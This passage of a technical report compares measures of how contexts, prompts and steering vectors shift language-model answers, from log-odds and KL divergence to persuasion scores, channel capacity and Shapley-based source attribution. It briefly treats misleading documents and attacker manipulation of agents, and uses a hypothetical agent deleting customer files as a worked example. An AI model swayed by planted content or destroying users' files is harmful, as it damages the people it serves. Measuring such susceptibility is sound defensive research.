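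| 50% → 80% | 1 → 4 | 0 → 1.39 | 1.386 | 30 |

In the top row, a probability of 2% corresponds to odds of 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying these odds by four gives 0.0816, which converts back to a probability of 0.0816/1.0816, or 7.5%. The other two rows have equal effects in percentage points because they mirror each other around 50%. Multiplying the odds by four again from 80% would add only 14 points. KL divergence gives a different value for each of the three rows.

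For small shifts there is a convenient approximation:

$$\text{change in probability} \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

A shift of 0.1 nats is worth about 2.5 points at 50% and 0.2 points at 2%.

Log-odds also give the same effect size for both sides of a choice. If option A rises from 50% to 80%, B falls from 50% to 20%, and their log-odds shift by +1.386 and −1.386. The ratio of new to old probability is 1.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so with ratios the apparent size of the effect would depend on which option the experimenter reported.

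The false passages shown to o4-mini are a good test of how much the choice of scale matters. In points, telling the model to prioritise the passage had almost four times as large an effect on older questions (34% to 87%) as on newer ones (81% to 94%). In log-odds the shifts are 2.56 and 1.30 nats, so the effect was about twice as large. The lack of room explains part of the difference, but on this scale the instruction was still weaker on the newer questions. (These are rates over many questions, and averaging can itself distort a log-odds shift.)

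### Choices with more than two options

A language model gives each possible next token a score, $z_i$, and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \ln\frac{p_i}{p_k} = z_i - z_k.$$

Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator, so the log-odds between two options depend only on their own scores. This is why leaving out tokens other than A and B didn't change the ratio in the first two-letter example, where 0.54/0.36 and 0.60/0.40 both equal 1.5.

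Kawada and Kellis define the shift between a pair of answers as the change in the log-odds of one over the other. Reversing the pair reverses the sign, and the shift for A over B plus the shift for B over C equals the shift for A over C. With five options, four numbers therefore determine all ten pairwise shifts.

The alternative is to compare one option with all the rest, using $\ln[p_i/(1-p_i)]$. The two methods can disagree even about the direction of an effect. Suppose an assistant is choosing between three places to stay, and then reads a page that complains about the central hotel and praises the hostel:

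| Option | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap hotel | 30% | 25% |
| Central hotel | 60% | 25% |
| Hostel | 10% | 50% |

The cheap hotel's odds against the central one doubled from 1:2 to 1:1, a shift of +0.69 nats, but its odds against both alternatives combined fell from 30:70 to 25:75, a shift of −0.25 nats. The pairwise shift is the right measure of whether the page made the assistant prefer the cheap hotel to the central one. The cheap hotel's owner, who cares about bookings, needs the shift against both alternatives.

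Comparing one option with all the rest also breaks the rule that independent evidence adds. Say answers A, B and C are equally likely. One document makes B ten times less likely relative to the other two answers, and a second document does the same to C. Either document alone raises A from 33% to 48%, a shift of 0.60 nats. Together they raise it to 83%, a shift of 2.30 nats, which is nearly twice the sum of the separate shifts. The pairwise shifts still add, because the first document contributes 2.30 nats to A over B and the second contributes nothing. *Nonextensibility beyond the binary case*, a section of E. T. Jaynes's probability textbook, gives a more general result for more than two hypotheses. If pieces of evidence are independent given each hypothesis and also given its negation, at most one of them can change the probability of any particular hypothesis.

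The size of a pairwise shift depends on which two options are compared. When Kawada and Kellis showed models a candidate answer to an arithmetic problem, the message also moved other nearby wrong answers, by a median of 0.9 to 3.0 nats depending on the model. A report should therefore name both options and say which strings count as each, since a model can write "Yes" with or without a full stop. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several such variants before taking the logarithm. Because some variants begin with the same text, it treats the result as a relative score, not the probability of an answer.

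### Large shifts with little effect

A shift of 4 nats multiplies the odds by about 55. It raises an option that starts at 12% to 88%, but one that starts at 0.01% only to 0.54%. If the model always gives its most probable answer, the second shift doesn't change its answer.

Kawada and Kellis found a sharp threshold of this kind. In their arithmetic tests, models gave the proposed answer in 78% to 100% of trials when its probability was above one half, and in 2% to 7% when it was below. After allowing for the models' earlier preferences, the push towards the proposed answer ranged from 7 to 36 nats across models. A push of 36 nats multiplies the odds by about four quadrillion, but once an answer is practically certain, further nats have no visible effect on how often the model gives it.

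Extreme probabilities are also hard to measure by counting answers. If a model chooses an option once in 120 answers, one more such answer raises the log-odds by 0.70 nats. At 60 out of 120, one more raises them by 0.03. At zero out of 120 the log-odds are minus infinity, and analysts often add half an answer to each count to get a finite number, so the result depends partly on that correction. GPT-5.6 Sol's response to stories of failure, a fall from 50.5% to 0.5%, is a shift of −5.3 nats. Had the final rate been 1%, the shift would have been −4.6 nats, although the fall in percentage points would have been almost the same. Token probabilities avoid zero counts, but a difference between two negligible probabilities can still produce a large shift in log-odds.

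### A shift is not always evidence

Anyone can calculate a log-odds shift from two probabilities. Calling it a weight of evidence assumes that the model updated as Bayes' rule requires, and models often don't. One requirement is that earlier preferences keep their full weight when new evidence arrives. Kawada and Kellis found that nine models kept only 20% to 65% of theirs:

$$\text{final log-odds} = w \times \text{initial log-odds} + \text{push from the message}, \qquad 0.20 \le w \le 0.65.$$

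This makes the shift depend on where the model started, so the same message can have different effects even when measured in log-odds. With $w = 0.5$ and a push of 5 nats, a model that starts at −4 ends at +3, a shift of 7, while one that starts at +4 ends at +7, a shift of 3.

A model can also move towards an answer that it is able to reject. Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles that ask for a set of true and false values satisfying a list of conditions. Qwen3-32B correctly rejected every proposed solution that broke a condition when asked to check them separately, but it adopted all of those same solutions when messages proposed them as answers to the puzzles. The messages shifted the model's answers without giving it a good reason to change them.

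Larger models may fit the Bayesian description better. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) compared models' observed updates with those predicted by Bayes' rule and found a higher correlation in larger and more capable models across five families. A steering vector needs a different interpretation because it contains no statement whose likelihood could be assessed. Bigelow and colleagues treat it as a change to the model's prior log-odds, and examples in the prompt as evidence. The measured shift is the same under either interpretation.

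### When to use percentage points

Percentage points are better for measuring how many decisions will change. If a lender uses a model for 10,000 applications, multiplying the odds of approval by four produces about 550 extra approvals from a starting rate of 2% and 3,000 from a rate of 20%. The shift is 1.386 nats in both cases, but the lender's costs depend on the number of extra approvals. For the same reason, it makes sense that *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* reports its main results as rates at which models reversed a decision, such as 11.5% and 18.4% for GPT-4o-mini in two conditions, a difference of 6.9 points. It uses log-odds only as an additional diagnostic.

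Percentage points are also safer when rates come from small counts and some of them are zero. Log-odds are more useful for comparing inputs whose effects were measured from different starting probabilities, or for predicting what two inputs will do together. For rare but serious actions, neither figure is enough alone. If an agent's probability of deleting a customer's files rises from 0.01% to 0.54%, the change is about half a percentage point, or 4 nats, but the expected number of deletions over a million tasks rises from 100 to about 5,400. Readers can calculate all three figures if they are given the starting and final probabilities.

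## Distances between answer distributions: information and transport measures

A log-odds shift compares two options at a time. With three or more options, the experimenter has to choose which comparison to report, and in the hotel example two reasonable choices gave shifts of opposite sign for the cheap hotel. A distance between probability distributions avoids this choice by comparing the probabilities of all the options with and without the input and expressing the whole change as one number. The calculation is the same whether the input is a steering vector or a paragraph of text.

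### Total variation, KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence

*Total variation* is the largest change in the probability of any option or group of options. Writing $p_i$ for the probabilities with the input and $q_i$ for those without it,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

The page about the central hotel and the hostel changed the three options by −5, −35 and +40 points, so the total variation is 0.40. With only two options, total variation is the absolute percentage-point effect divided by 100. Like that effect, it must be small when an input raises a probability already near 1 or lowers one already near 0.

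*KL divergence* (short for Kullback-Leibler) uses ratios instead of differences:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Each option contributes the logarithm of the factor by which its probability changed, weighted by its new probability. For an option that rises from 20% to 50%, this gives

$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} = 0.458 - 0.235 = 0.223 \text{ nats}.$$

If an observer sees only the model's answers and has to work out whether the input was present, each answer provides some of what Good described as weight of evidence. When the input was present, the KL divergence in nats is the average weight of evidence per answer. At 0.223 nats per answer, the observer needs about 13 answers to go from even odds to 20 to 1. For a rise from 2% to 7.5%, the observer needs about 65.

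*Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares both distributions with their midpoint $M$ and averages the results:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(Q\,\|\,M).$$

*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence to score how far a persuader changes the beliefs of a model playing a sceptic, because it is symmetric and always finite. KL divergence is asymmetric and can be infinite. This happens, for example, when KL divergence is calculated from raw counts and an option never appears in the answers without the input but appears once with it. The Jensen-Shannon divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

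All three rows below have the same log-odds shift, 1.386 nats.

| Probability | KL, after relative to before | KL, before relative to after | Jensen-Shannon | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% → 7.5% | 0.046 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.055 |
| 20% → 50% | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.051 | 0.300 |
| 50% → 80% | 0.193 | 0.223 | 0.051 | 0.300 |

The KL divergence in the second row is nearly five times that in the first. An identity for two-way choices shows why. Adding the two orders of KL divergence gives the change in probability multiplied by the log-odds shift:

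$$D(P\,\|\,Q) + D(Q\,\|\,P) = (p_1 - p_0)\,\Delta.$$

When a probability moves from 20% to 50%, the KL divergences in the two directions are 0.223 and 0.193. Their sum, 0.416, equals the change in probability (0.30) times the change in log-odds (1.386). Near 0% or 100%, a large log-odds shift changes the probability only slightly, so this product stays small. If an agent's probability of deleting files rises from 0.01% to 0.54%, its log-odds shift by 4 nats, but the KL divergence is only 0.016.

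Researchers compute KL divergence in both orders, and the results can differ greatly, so two papers' figures are comparable only if both use the same order. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) measures how a context changes a model's choice of pronoun by taking the divergence of the answers with the context relative to those without it. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) takes the divergence of the original distribution relative to the steered one, and picks the largest steering strength from a list that keeps this divergence below a threshold. If a steering vector raises one option from 0.01% to 50%, the divergence is 3.91 nats with the steered distribution first and 0.69 with the original first. A cap of 1 nat would therefore block this vector in the first order and allow it in the second.

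### Direction and addition

KL divergence does not show the direction of a change. If a probability starts at 50%, a rise to 80% and a fall to 20% both give a divergence of 0.193 nats. This is a serious gap when measuring persuasion, but it does no harm in *Neural Procedural Memory*, where the aim is to limit how much the vector disturbs the model in any direction.

KL divergences also don't add. In the corrigibility test on Llama 2, the KL divergence was 0.107 nats for the system prompt alone and 0.154 for the steering vector alone. These total 0.26, but the two together produced 0.33. For small shifts the reason is simple:

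$$D(P\,\|\,Q) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\Delta^2.$$

For small shifts, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in log-odds, so two equal inputs that push the same way produce about four times the divergence of one, and two that cancel produce none. Taking the square root would make the measure roughly proportional to the size of the shift, but would not recover its sign. Changes in log-probability keep their sign and can roughly add. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) represents each model by the log-probabilities it assigns to a set of responses, then repeats the prompt, adds a phrase asking for step-by-step reasoning, or does both. The shift from both edits together was roughly the sum of their separate shifts.

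The square appears again with steering vectors. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, approximate the KL divergence that a vector $v$ causes at strength $m$ as

$$D \approx \frac{m^2}{2}\,v^{\top} G\, v,$$

where the matrix $G$ describes how strongly the later layers react to small changes in each direction. (For small changes the two orders of KL divergence nearly agree, so the same formula serves for both.) They tested the formula on four open models with 64 random directions at 14 strengths, and the predicted divergence closely tracked the observed one. Doubling the strength therefore roughly quadruples the divergence. The sensitivity is also concentrated in very few directions. Depending on the model, the median number of effective directions was between 23 and 47, or about 1% of those available, so two vectors of the same length can have very different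 effects.

Shafran and Geva also show that KL divergence captures only part of a vector's effect. They define a concept's expression as the total probability of words associated with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. For a small push, the change in this probability is the product of three factors: how far the vector moves the model's outputs in general, how much room the concept has to move, and the correlation between the two kinds of change. KL divergence depends only on the first factor. When the correlation is negative, a vector built to promote a concept suppresses it, and its KL divergence can be just as large. The correlation varied widely with the text the model was processing, so measuring it once for a vector is not enough.

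### Persuasion and susceptibility scores

A model that has read the novels in training has reason to doubt that Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are friends, even if a prompt says that they hugged. It knows nothing about Susie and Alia, so a hug should settle the matter. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted to measure this difference, and they introduced two scores that later work has built on. The *persuasion score* of a context $c$ for a question $q$ is a KL divergence summed over the possible answers $a$:

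$$\psi(c,q) = \sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\ln\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}.$$

The *susceptibility score* is a property of the question, and averages the persuasion scores over all contexts:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c,q) = I(C;A\mid q).$$

This average is the *mutual information* between context and answer, which measures how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a model says yes 80% of the time after one context and 20% after another, and the two are equally common, so it says yes 50% of the time overall. Each context's persuasion score is 0.193 nats, and so is the question's susceptibility. The maximum susceptibility for a two-way choice is 0.693 nats.

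In Zheng and colleagues' study of organisational decisions, Claude Opus 4.7 chose the bolder option 0.7% of the time after reading about failures and 82.8% of the time after reading about successes. For Gemma 4 E4B, the figures were 39.8% and 58.9%. If the two passages are equally common, the mutual information calculated from these averages is 0.43 nats for Claude and 0.018 for Gemma. Claude's mutual information is therefore 23 times Gemma's, although its gap in percentage points is only about four times as wide, so reading mutual information as a proportional scale exaggerates such differences.

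Du and colleagues tested their scores on 122 relations from YAGO, a database of facts, such as the relation between countries and their capitals. For each relation they took 50 real names, had GPT-4 invent 50 more, and built 600 contexts. A third of the contexts made a plain claim ("The capital of X is Y"), a third made it assertively with a word such as "definitely", and a third denied it. They asked two open questions and two yes-or-no questions per relation, and ran six models from Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. To save computation, they used the probabilities of the next token instead of those of whole answers, which makes the score less precise when two competing answers begin with the same token.

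The scores passed some checks. In every model, contexts that mentioned the entity in the question scored significantly higher than contexts about something else for at least 95% of open questions and at least 83% of yes-or-no questions. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 open questions and 61 of the 122 yes-or-no questions. Names that appeared more often near the correct answer in the training data also tended to be less susceptible, although the correlation was weak (−0.23).

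The most direct check gave weaker results. If the score measures persuasion, contexts that got the model to give the answer they suggested should score higher than contexts that left the original answer in place. This held with statistical significance for 59% of open questions but only 34% of yes-or-no questions. Du and colleagues suspect that words in the context have a side effect on yes-or-no answers, for instance that "not" makes "No" more likely. The score's lack of a sign may also contribute, because a context that strengthens the original answer raises the score too. Moving that answer from 60% to 90%, for example, gives a KL divergence of 0.23 nats. This can easily happen on yes-or-no questions, where probability moves only between two answers.

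It is easy to read $p(a\mid q)$ in the formula as the model's answers with no context, and Nguyen and colleagues describe the persuasion score as a comparison of the answers before and after the context. But the susceptibility score equals the mutual information only if $p(a\mid q)$ is the average over contexts, and Du and colleagues derive it that way. They weight their sampled contexts equally, so a context's score depends on the others in the sample. Take a context after which the model says yes 80% of the time:

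| Other context in the sample | Average | Persuasion score of the 80% context (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes 20% of the time | 50% | 0.193 |
| Yes 60% of the time | 70% | 0.026 |
| Yes 80% of the time | 80% | 0 |

The model reacted to the context in exactly the same way in each row. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend on the sample, which may not represent other applications. A susceptibility score from a set of mild contexts can't be compared with one from a set of aggressive ones.

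Using the answers without a context as the reference brings back an effect that mutual information leaves out. With $P_c$ for the answers after context $c$, $\bar{P}$ for their average and $P_0$ for the answers without a context,

$$\sum_c p(c)\,D(P_c\,\|\,P_0) = I(C;A) + D(\bar{P}\,\|\,P_0).$$

The last term is the movement that all the contexts share. In the life-saving task, GPT-5.2 moved towards saving the young whichever group the user preferred. The mutual information between the user's preference and the choice is 0.019 nats, while the shared movement is 0.126. A susceptibility score would therefore leave out most of the effect of user preferences on this model.

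### Distance to a target answer

Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the persuasion score, repaired the missing direction by naming a target. Their *targeted persuasion score* is the distance from the model's answers to the target before the context, minus the distance after it:

$$\mathrm{TPS} = W(P_{\text{before}},\sigma) - W(P_{\text{after}},\sigma).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the target distribution, which usually gives one answer a probability of 1, and $W$ is the *Wasserstein distance*. A *cost function* assigns a weight to each unit of probability moved from one answer to another, and $W$ is the smallest total weight needed to turn one distribution into the other. A positive score means that the context brought the model closer to the target.

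The choice of cost function decides what counts as close. In the basic version, moving probability to the target from any other answer costs 1. The distance is then one minus the target's probability, so the score is simply the change in that probability:

$$\mathrm{BasicTPS} = p(a^*\mid c,q) - p(a^*\mid q).$$

This is the percentage-point effect divided by 100, with its familiar lack of room near the ends.

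For film ratings from 0 to 9, Nguyen and colleagues define the distance between two ratings as their difference divided by 9. Suppose the target is 9, and a model divides its probability equally between 3 and 5 but gives a 7 with certainty after reading a favourable review. Its average distance from the target falls from 5/9 to 2/9, so the review scores 0.33. The basic version gives zero, because the probability of a 9 hasn't changed. For answers in words, they use another model to measure how far apart the meanings are. The rating version as defined has a flaw, because it treats any answer outside the scale as zero distance from every rating. A context that made the model refuse to give a number would therefore count as highly persuasive towards any rating, so experimenters also need to report how much probability lies on valid answers.

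The rating version revealed an effect of position. For each of 1,000 films, Nguyen and colleagues wrote ten reviews, nine positive and one negative, and placed the negative review at each of the ten positions in turn. They counted a position's score as an outlier if it differed from the median by more than three times the typical deviation. In four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the negative review had more influence at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle, especially in the smallest model. The models' top-rated answers showed no such pattern, and the basic version showed it less clearly.

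The same score can compare two kinds of prompt. Nguyen and colleagues had a Qwen model place sentences from British party manifestos on a five-point scale from left to right, with the experts' average rating as the target. Adding long technical definitions to the prompt moved the model towards the experts by an average of only 0.011 on social issues and 0.016 on economic ones. Adding five examples of expert ratings moved it 0.062 towards the experts on social issues but 0.072 away from them on economic ones. KL divergence would have been positive for both of these shifts, even though they went in opposite directions.

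A target can also help compare models that have different profiles before prompting. *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024) measures how far prompts shift a model's profile on a personality dimension, again with the Wasserstein distance, and divides by the distance between the two most extreme profiles that prompting could produce. This index runs from −1 to 1. It corrects for a model whose profile could shift only a little, but an index of 0.5 can then represent a large change in one model and a slight one in another.

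The targeted score needs a finite list of answers, which rules out essays and computer programs. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) instead scores a single finished output. It takes the length of the shortest description the model would need to produce that output, adds a penalty for time spent reasoning, and defines the prompt's value as the amount by which the prompt lowers the total. A hint can therefore have value even if the model would have reached the same solution without it after longer reasoning. The other measures here would score this hint at zero, since the final answer has the same probability with or without it.

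### Cutting a causal arrow

In the experiments so far, a researcher chose the context the model read. In a deployed system, the context often depends on the question. Suppose a search tool returns documents that share the slant of the user's question, and in every logged case the model's answer shares it too. This log is consistent with a model that follows the document and ignores the question's slant, but also with one that follows the question's slant and ignores the document.

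When both slants are equally common, the mutual information between document and answer is 0.693 nats in both systems, even though one model ignores the document. The *conditional* mutual information given the question's slant is zero in both systems, because the document adds no information once that slant is known. That value is wrong for the model that follows the document.

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying Causal Influences*, designed a measure for such cases. They draw the system as a graph in which an arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that $X$ directly affects $Y$, and they treat each arrow as a wire. To measure an arrow's strength:

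1. Cut the wire from $X$ to $Y$.
2. Feed the loose end with values of $X$ drawn at random in their usual proportions, independently of everything else.
3. Calculate the KL divergence of the original system's behaviour relative to the behaviour after the cut.

If $Z$ is the only other cause of $Y$, the result is

$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z)\,\ln\frac{P(y\mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'}P(y\mid x',z)\,P(x')}.$$

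In the search example, cutting the wire means giving the model a document chosen at random from those the tool usually returns. A model that follows the document now agrees with the question's slant only half the time, so the strength is ln(1/0.5), or 0.693 nats. A model that ignores the document answers as before, so the strength is zero. The measure separates the two models, but calculating it requires an experiment to find out how each model responds to combinations of question and document that never appear in the log.

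Janzing and colleagues justify the definition with five postulates:

1. If a set of arrows has zero strength, the graph without those arrows still describes the system correctly.
2. If $X$ and $Y$ are the only variables and $X$ causes $Y$, the arrow's strength is their mutual information.
3. The strength depends only on how $Y$ responds to its direct causes and on how often each combination of those causes occurs.
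4. The strength is never less than the mutual information between $X$ and $Y$ when the other causes of $Y$ are held fixed.
5. If a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every part of the set.

They don't insist that every reasonable measure must satisfy all five. The first rules out the average effect, the measure most experiments report. Suppose a document favours option A or B, and half the prompts include an instruction to choose the opposite of what the document recommends. If the model obeys perfectly, it chooses A half the time whichever option the document favours. The document's average effect is zero percentage points, and the log-odds shift calculated from the averages is also zero, even though the document determines every answer once we know whether the prompt includes the instruction. The strength of the document's arrow, by contrast, is 0.693 nats.

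When the researcher assigns contexts at random, the strength of the arrow is the mutual information given the other causes. The susceptibility score is therefore a special case, and its average over contexts corresponds to feeding random inputs into the cut arrow. Like any KL divergence, this measure gives no direction and depends on which inputs are common. Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, add that the strength of an arrow is only one legitimate meaning of influence. If three authors extend a document in turn, the last could have changed all of it but may have contributed only a third. In a chain of agents that pass summaries to each other, an auditor would have to decide whether to measure how much each agent could have changed or how much it contributed.

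### Channel capacity

A context that appears once in a thousand prompts adds very little to the mutual information, however strongly it moves the model. To measure what an input *could* do, Claude Shannon's theory of communication has the notion of *channel capacity*. As *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) restates it, capacity is the highest mutual information that any pattern of use can achieve:

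$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

In the earlier example, a model says yes 80% of the time after one context and 20% after the other. If 90% of prompts contain the first context, the mutual information is 0.073 nats. If the two contexts are equally common, it is 0.193 nats, which is the capacity. Janzing and colleagues describe mutual information as factual influence and capacity as potential influence. They prefer mutual information, partly because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from sparse data. Capacity is more useful for testing whether an attacker could manipulate an agent, since the attacker decides which inputs occur.

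For a finite list of inputs and answers, the standard Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds the capacity. *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel* (2026) uses a version of it for a channel that loses symbols at random. The algorithm starts from any set of weights on the inputs and calculates the average answer distribution. It then gives more weight to inputs whose answer distributions are far from that average in KL divergence, rescales the weights to sum to one, and repeats. In the terms of Du and colleagues, each round shifts weight towards the contexts with the highest persuasion scores. By the end, every context that still has weight has the same score, which is the capacity.

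Capacity provides very little information about a two-way decision when the prompts are unrestricted, because any model that reliably follows the instructions "answer A" and "answer B" has a capacity close to the maximum of 0.693 nats. Capacity becomes informative when the experimenter limits the inputs, for instance to product reviews below a certain length or vectors below a certain strength, but its value then depends on those limits.

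Recent work also uses capacity to measure how much a prompt can tell a model about the task. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) defines the capacity of prompting as the highest mutual information between the user's intended task and the prompt, over all permitted ways of writing prompts. In one example, patients whose true pain differs slightly report the same number on a ten-point scale, so even a perfect model can't match the treatment to each of them exactly.

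Their main theorem puts a floor under the error. Suppose the user's task comes from a set of $K$ equally likely tasks with probability $\alpha$, and a model that must treat two of them identically has an average loss of at least $\delta$. If at most $B$ nats of information about the task reach the part of the model that solves it, the long-run expected loss is at least

$$\alpha\,\delta\left[1 - \frac{B + \ln 2}{\ln K}\right],$$

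or zero if the bracket is negative. With 1,024 tasks (10 bits) and 5 bits getting through, the bracket is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, and neither more training data nor a larger model can push the loss below 40% of $\alpha\delta$. The bound disappears once 9 bits get through. This is a limit on what users can communicate, and it doesn't show how far a given prompt would move a decision.

*Empowerment* applies the idea to an agent's influence on its surroundings. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) estimates the mutual information between an agent's actions and the states that follow, with the agent acting as it normally does. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) instead takes the maximum over all the ways a person could act, to measure the power that a robot leaves to a human. The 2026 paper also notes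 that capacity is meaningful in practice when a channel is used many times, so that coding can overcome the noise. An argument or a misleading search result often has only one chance to change a decision, and we can't tell from a capacity of 0.193 nats how likely it is to succeed on that occasion.

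## Attribution: dividing credit among elements present together

An assistant may read a system prompt, a user's question and ten search results before it answers. If these inputs together moved its decision by 2 nats, an auditor will want to know how much each one contributed. An *attribution score* is one element's share of an outcome when many elements are present together. It can differ a lot from the effect of adding that element alone, because each element's effect depends on what else the model has read.

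### Two copies of one document

Suppose an assistant recommends a hotel with probability 20%, and a search then returns two pages with the same favourable report. Either page alone raises the probability to 50%, a shift of 1.386 nats. The second page only repeats the first, so the probability is still 50% with both pages.

Adding either page alone to an empty context gives it a score of 1.386 nats. The two scores total 2.77, twice the actual shift. *Leave-one-out* instead removes one page from the full context and records the change. Removing either page changes nothing, so both score 0, and an auditor relying on these scores would conclude that the report had no influence.

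One set of scores accurately measures what each page would do alone, and the other what deleting it would change, but neither divides the 1.386 nats between the pages. The *Shapley value* does divide them. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. An element's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every possible order of adding the elements. Here, whichever page is added first adds 1.386 nats and the other adds 0, so each page scores 0.693.

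In general, let $D$ be the set of elements and $v(S)$ the log-odds shift when only the elements in $S$ are present. The score of element $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big].$$

The bracket is what $j$ adds to the elements in $S$, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those elements arrive before $j$. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, list the four axioms that only this formula satisfies:

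1. *Efficiency.* The scores add up to the whole shift.
2. *Symmetry.* Two elements that always contribute equally get equal scores.
3. *Dummy.* An element that never changes anything scores zero.
4. *Additivity.* If the outcome is the sum of two measures, such as the shifts on two questions, each element's score is the sum of its scores on the two.

Nematov and colleagues write that retrieved documents generally violate these axioms because their effects interact and aren't additive. This seems to confuse additivity across documents with the fourth axiom, which is about adding two outcome measures for the same documents and holds however strongly the documents interact. The researchers still defend the Shapley value on practical grounds, because averaging over all subsets captures influence that a single comparison would miss.

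Efficiency makes the Shapley value attractive for a common scale, since its scores are signed, measured in nats, and sum to the total shift. But a document's score depends on which other documents are present. If the search returns a third copy of the report, each page's score falls from 0.693 to 0.462, although no page has changed. A site that published its report twice, against one copy on a rival site, would get two thirds of the credit instead of half. This matters for proposals such as *MaxShapley* (2025), which uses Shapley values to credit sources fairly in AI search. It measures the value of a set of sources in a way that accounts for overlap and allows exact Shapley values to be calculated with little computation.

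### Different relationships, same score

The Shapley value also does not show how elements work together. Nematov and colleagues give the example of a question about the weather in the capital of an invented country. One document names the capital and another describes the weather there, so neither is useful without the other. The table compares such a pair with two copies and with two unrelated documents, assuming a joint shift of 1.386 nats in each case.

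| Pair of documents | Each added alone | Each removed from the pair | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 1.386 | 0 | 0.693 | −1.386 |
| Unrelated | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Useless apart | 0 | 1.386 | 0.693 | +1.386 |

The last column is the joint effect minus the sum of the two separate effects. It differs across the three cases, while the Shapley value is the same in all of them. Someone deciding which document to delete needs to know which case applies, because deleting one of two copies does nothing, while deleting one of an interdependent pair undoes the whole shift. *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a set of slides, suggests reporting interactions between the highest-scoring documents as well as their individual scores. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is already 45 for ten documents.

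In their tests on interdependent pairs, Nematov and colleagues found that every method gave more credit to the document containing the final answer. One question was about the salary of the most popular actor on an invented planet. The document identifying the actor scored much lower than the one giving the actor's name and salary, regardless of their order. They conclude that the methods undervalue the first step of the reasoning. But a model that had read only the salary document could have guessed the answer, since it mentions a highly paid actor, so the other document's low score may partly reflect how little the model needed it.

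### ContextCite: random removals and a linear fit

An exact Shapley value requires running the model on every subset of the elements. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, and a context of 98 sentences has about 3 × 10²⁹. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that its approximation assumes independent documents, while documents retrieved for one question tend to overlap.

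ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, gets by with a few dozen runs:

1. Split the context into sentences, let the model answer, and pick a statement from the answer.
2. Make a random selection of sentences, keeping each one with probability one half. Do this 32 times or more.
3. For each selection, run the model on the shortened context and calculate the probability it gives to the *original* statement, word for word. Convert this probability to log-odds.
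4. Fit a linear equation that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present.
5. Use each sentence's weight in the equation as its attribution score.

With $x_{ij}=1$ if selection $i$ contains sentence $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $y_i$ for the log-odds, the fit chooses the weights $w_j$ and a constant $b$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - b - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

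The last term penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. This kind of fit is called *LASSO*, and it suits the problem because most statements depend on only a handful of sentences. The number of runs needed then grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences, which is how 32 runs could be enough for a context of 98.

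The fit gives each of the two copies of the hotel report a weight of 0.693, or slightly less because of the penalty. This matches the Shapley value, but only because there are two copies. With five copies, each has a Shapley value of 0.277, and the total is still 1.386. The linear fit, ignoring the penalty, gives each copy 0.087, for a total of 0.43, because a copy now makes a difference only when the other four are all omitted, which happens in one selection in sixteen. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that the linear equation may fail when many sources repeat the same information.

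The ContextCite paper tests its scores in two ways. One test removes the highest-scoring sentences and records how far the log-probability of the original statement falls. The other selects new random sets of sentences, adds up the scores in each set, and calculates the rank correlation between these sums and the probabilities the model actually gives. On up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections of questions and news articles, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. The rank correlation was lower for single words than for sentences, perhaps because words depend on each other more.

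A good rank correlation doesn't mean the sizes are right. For the two hotel pages, the correlation between the fitted and actual values over all four combinations is 0.82. Yet the equation predicts that removing one of the two pages lowers the value by 0.693 nats, and the true drop is zero.

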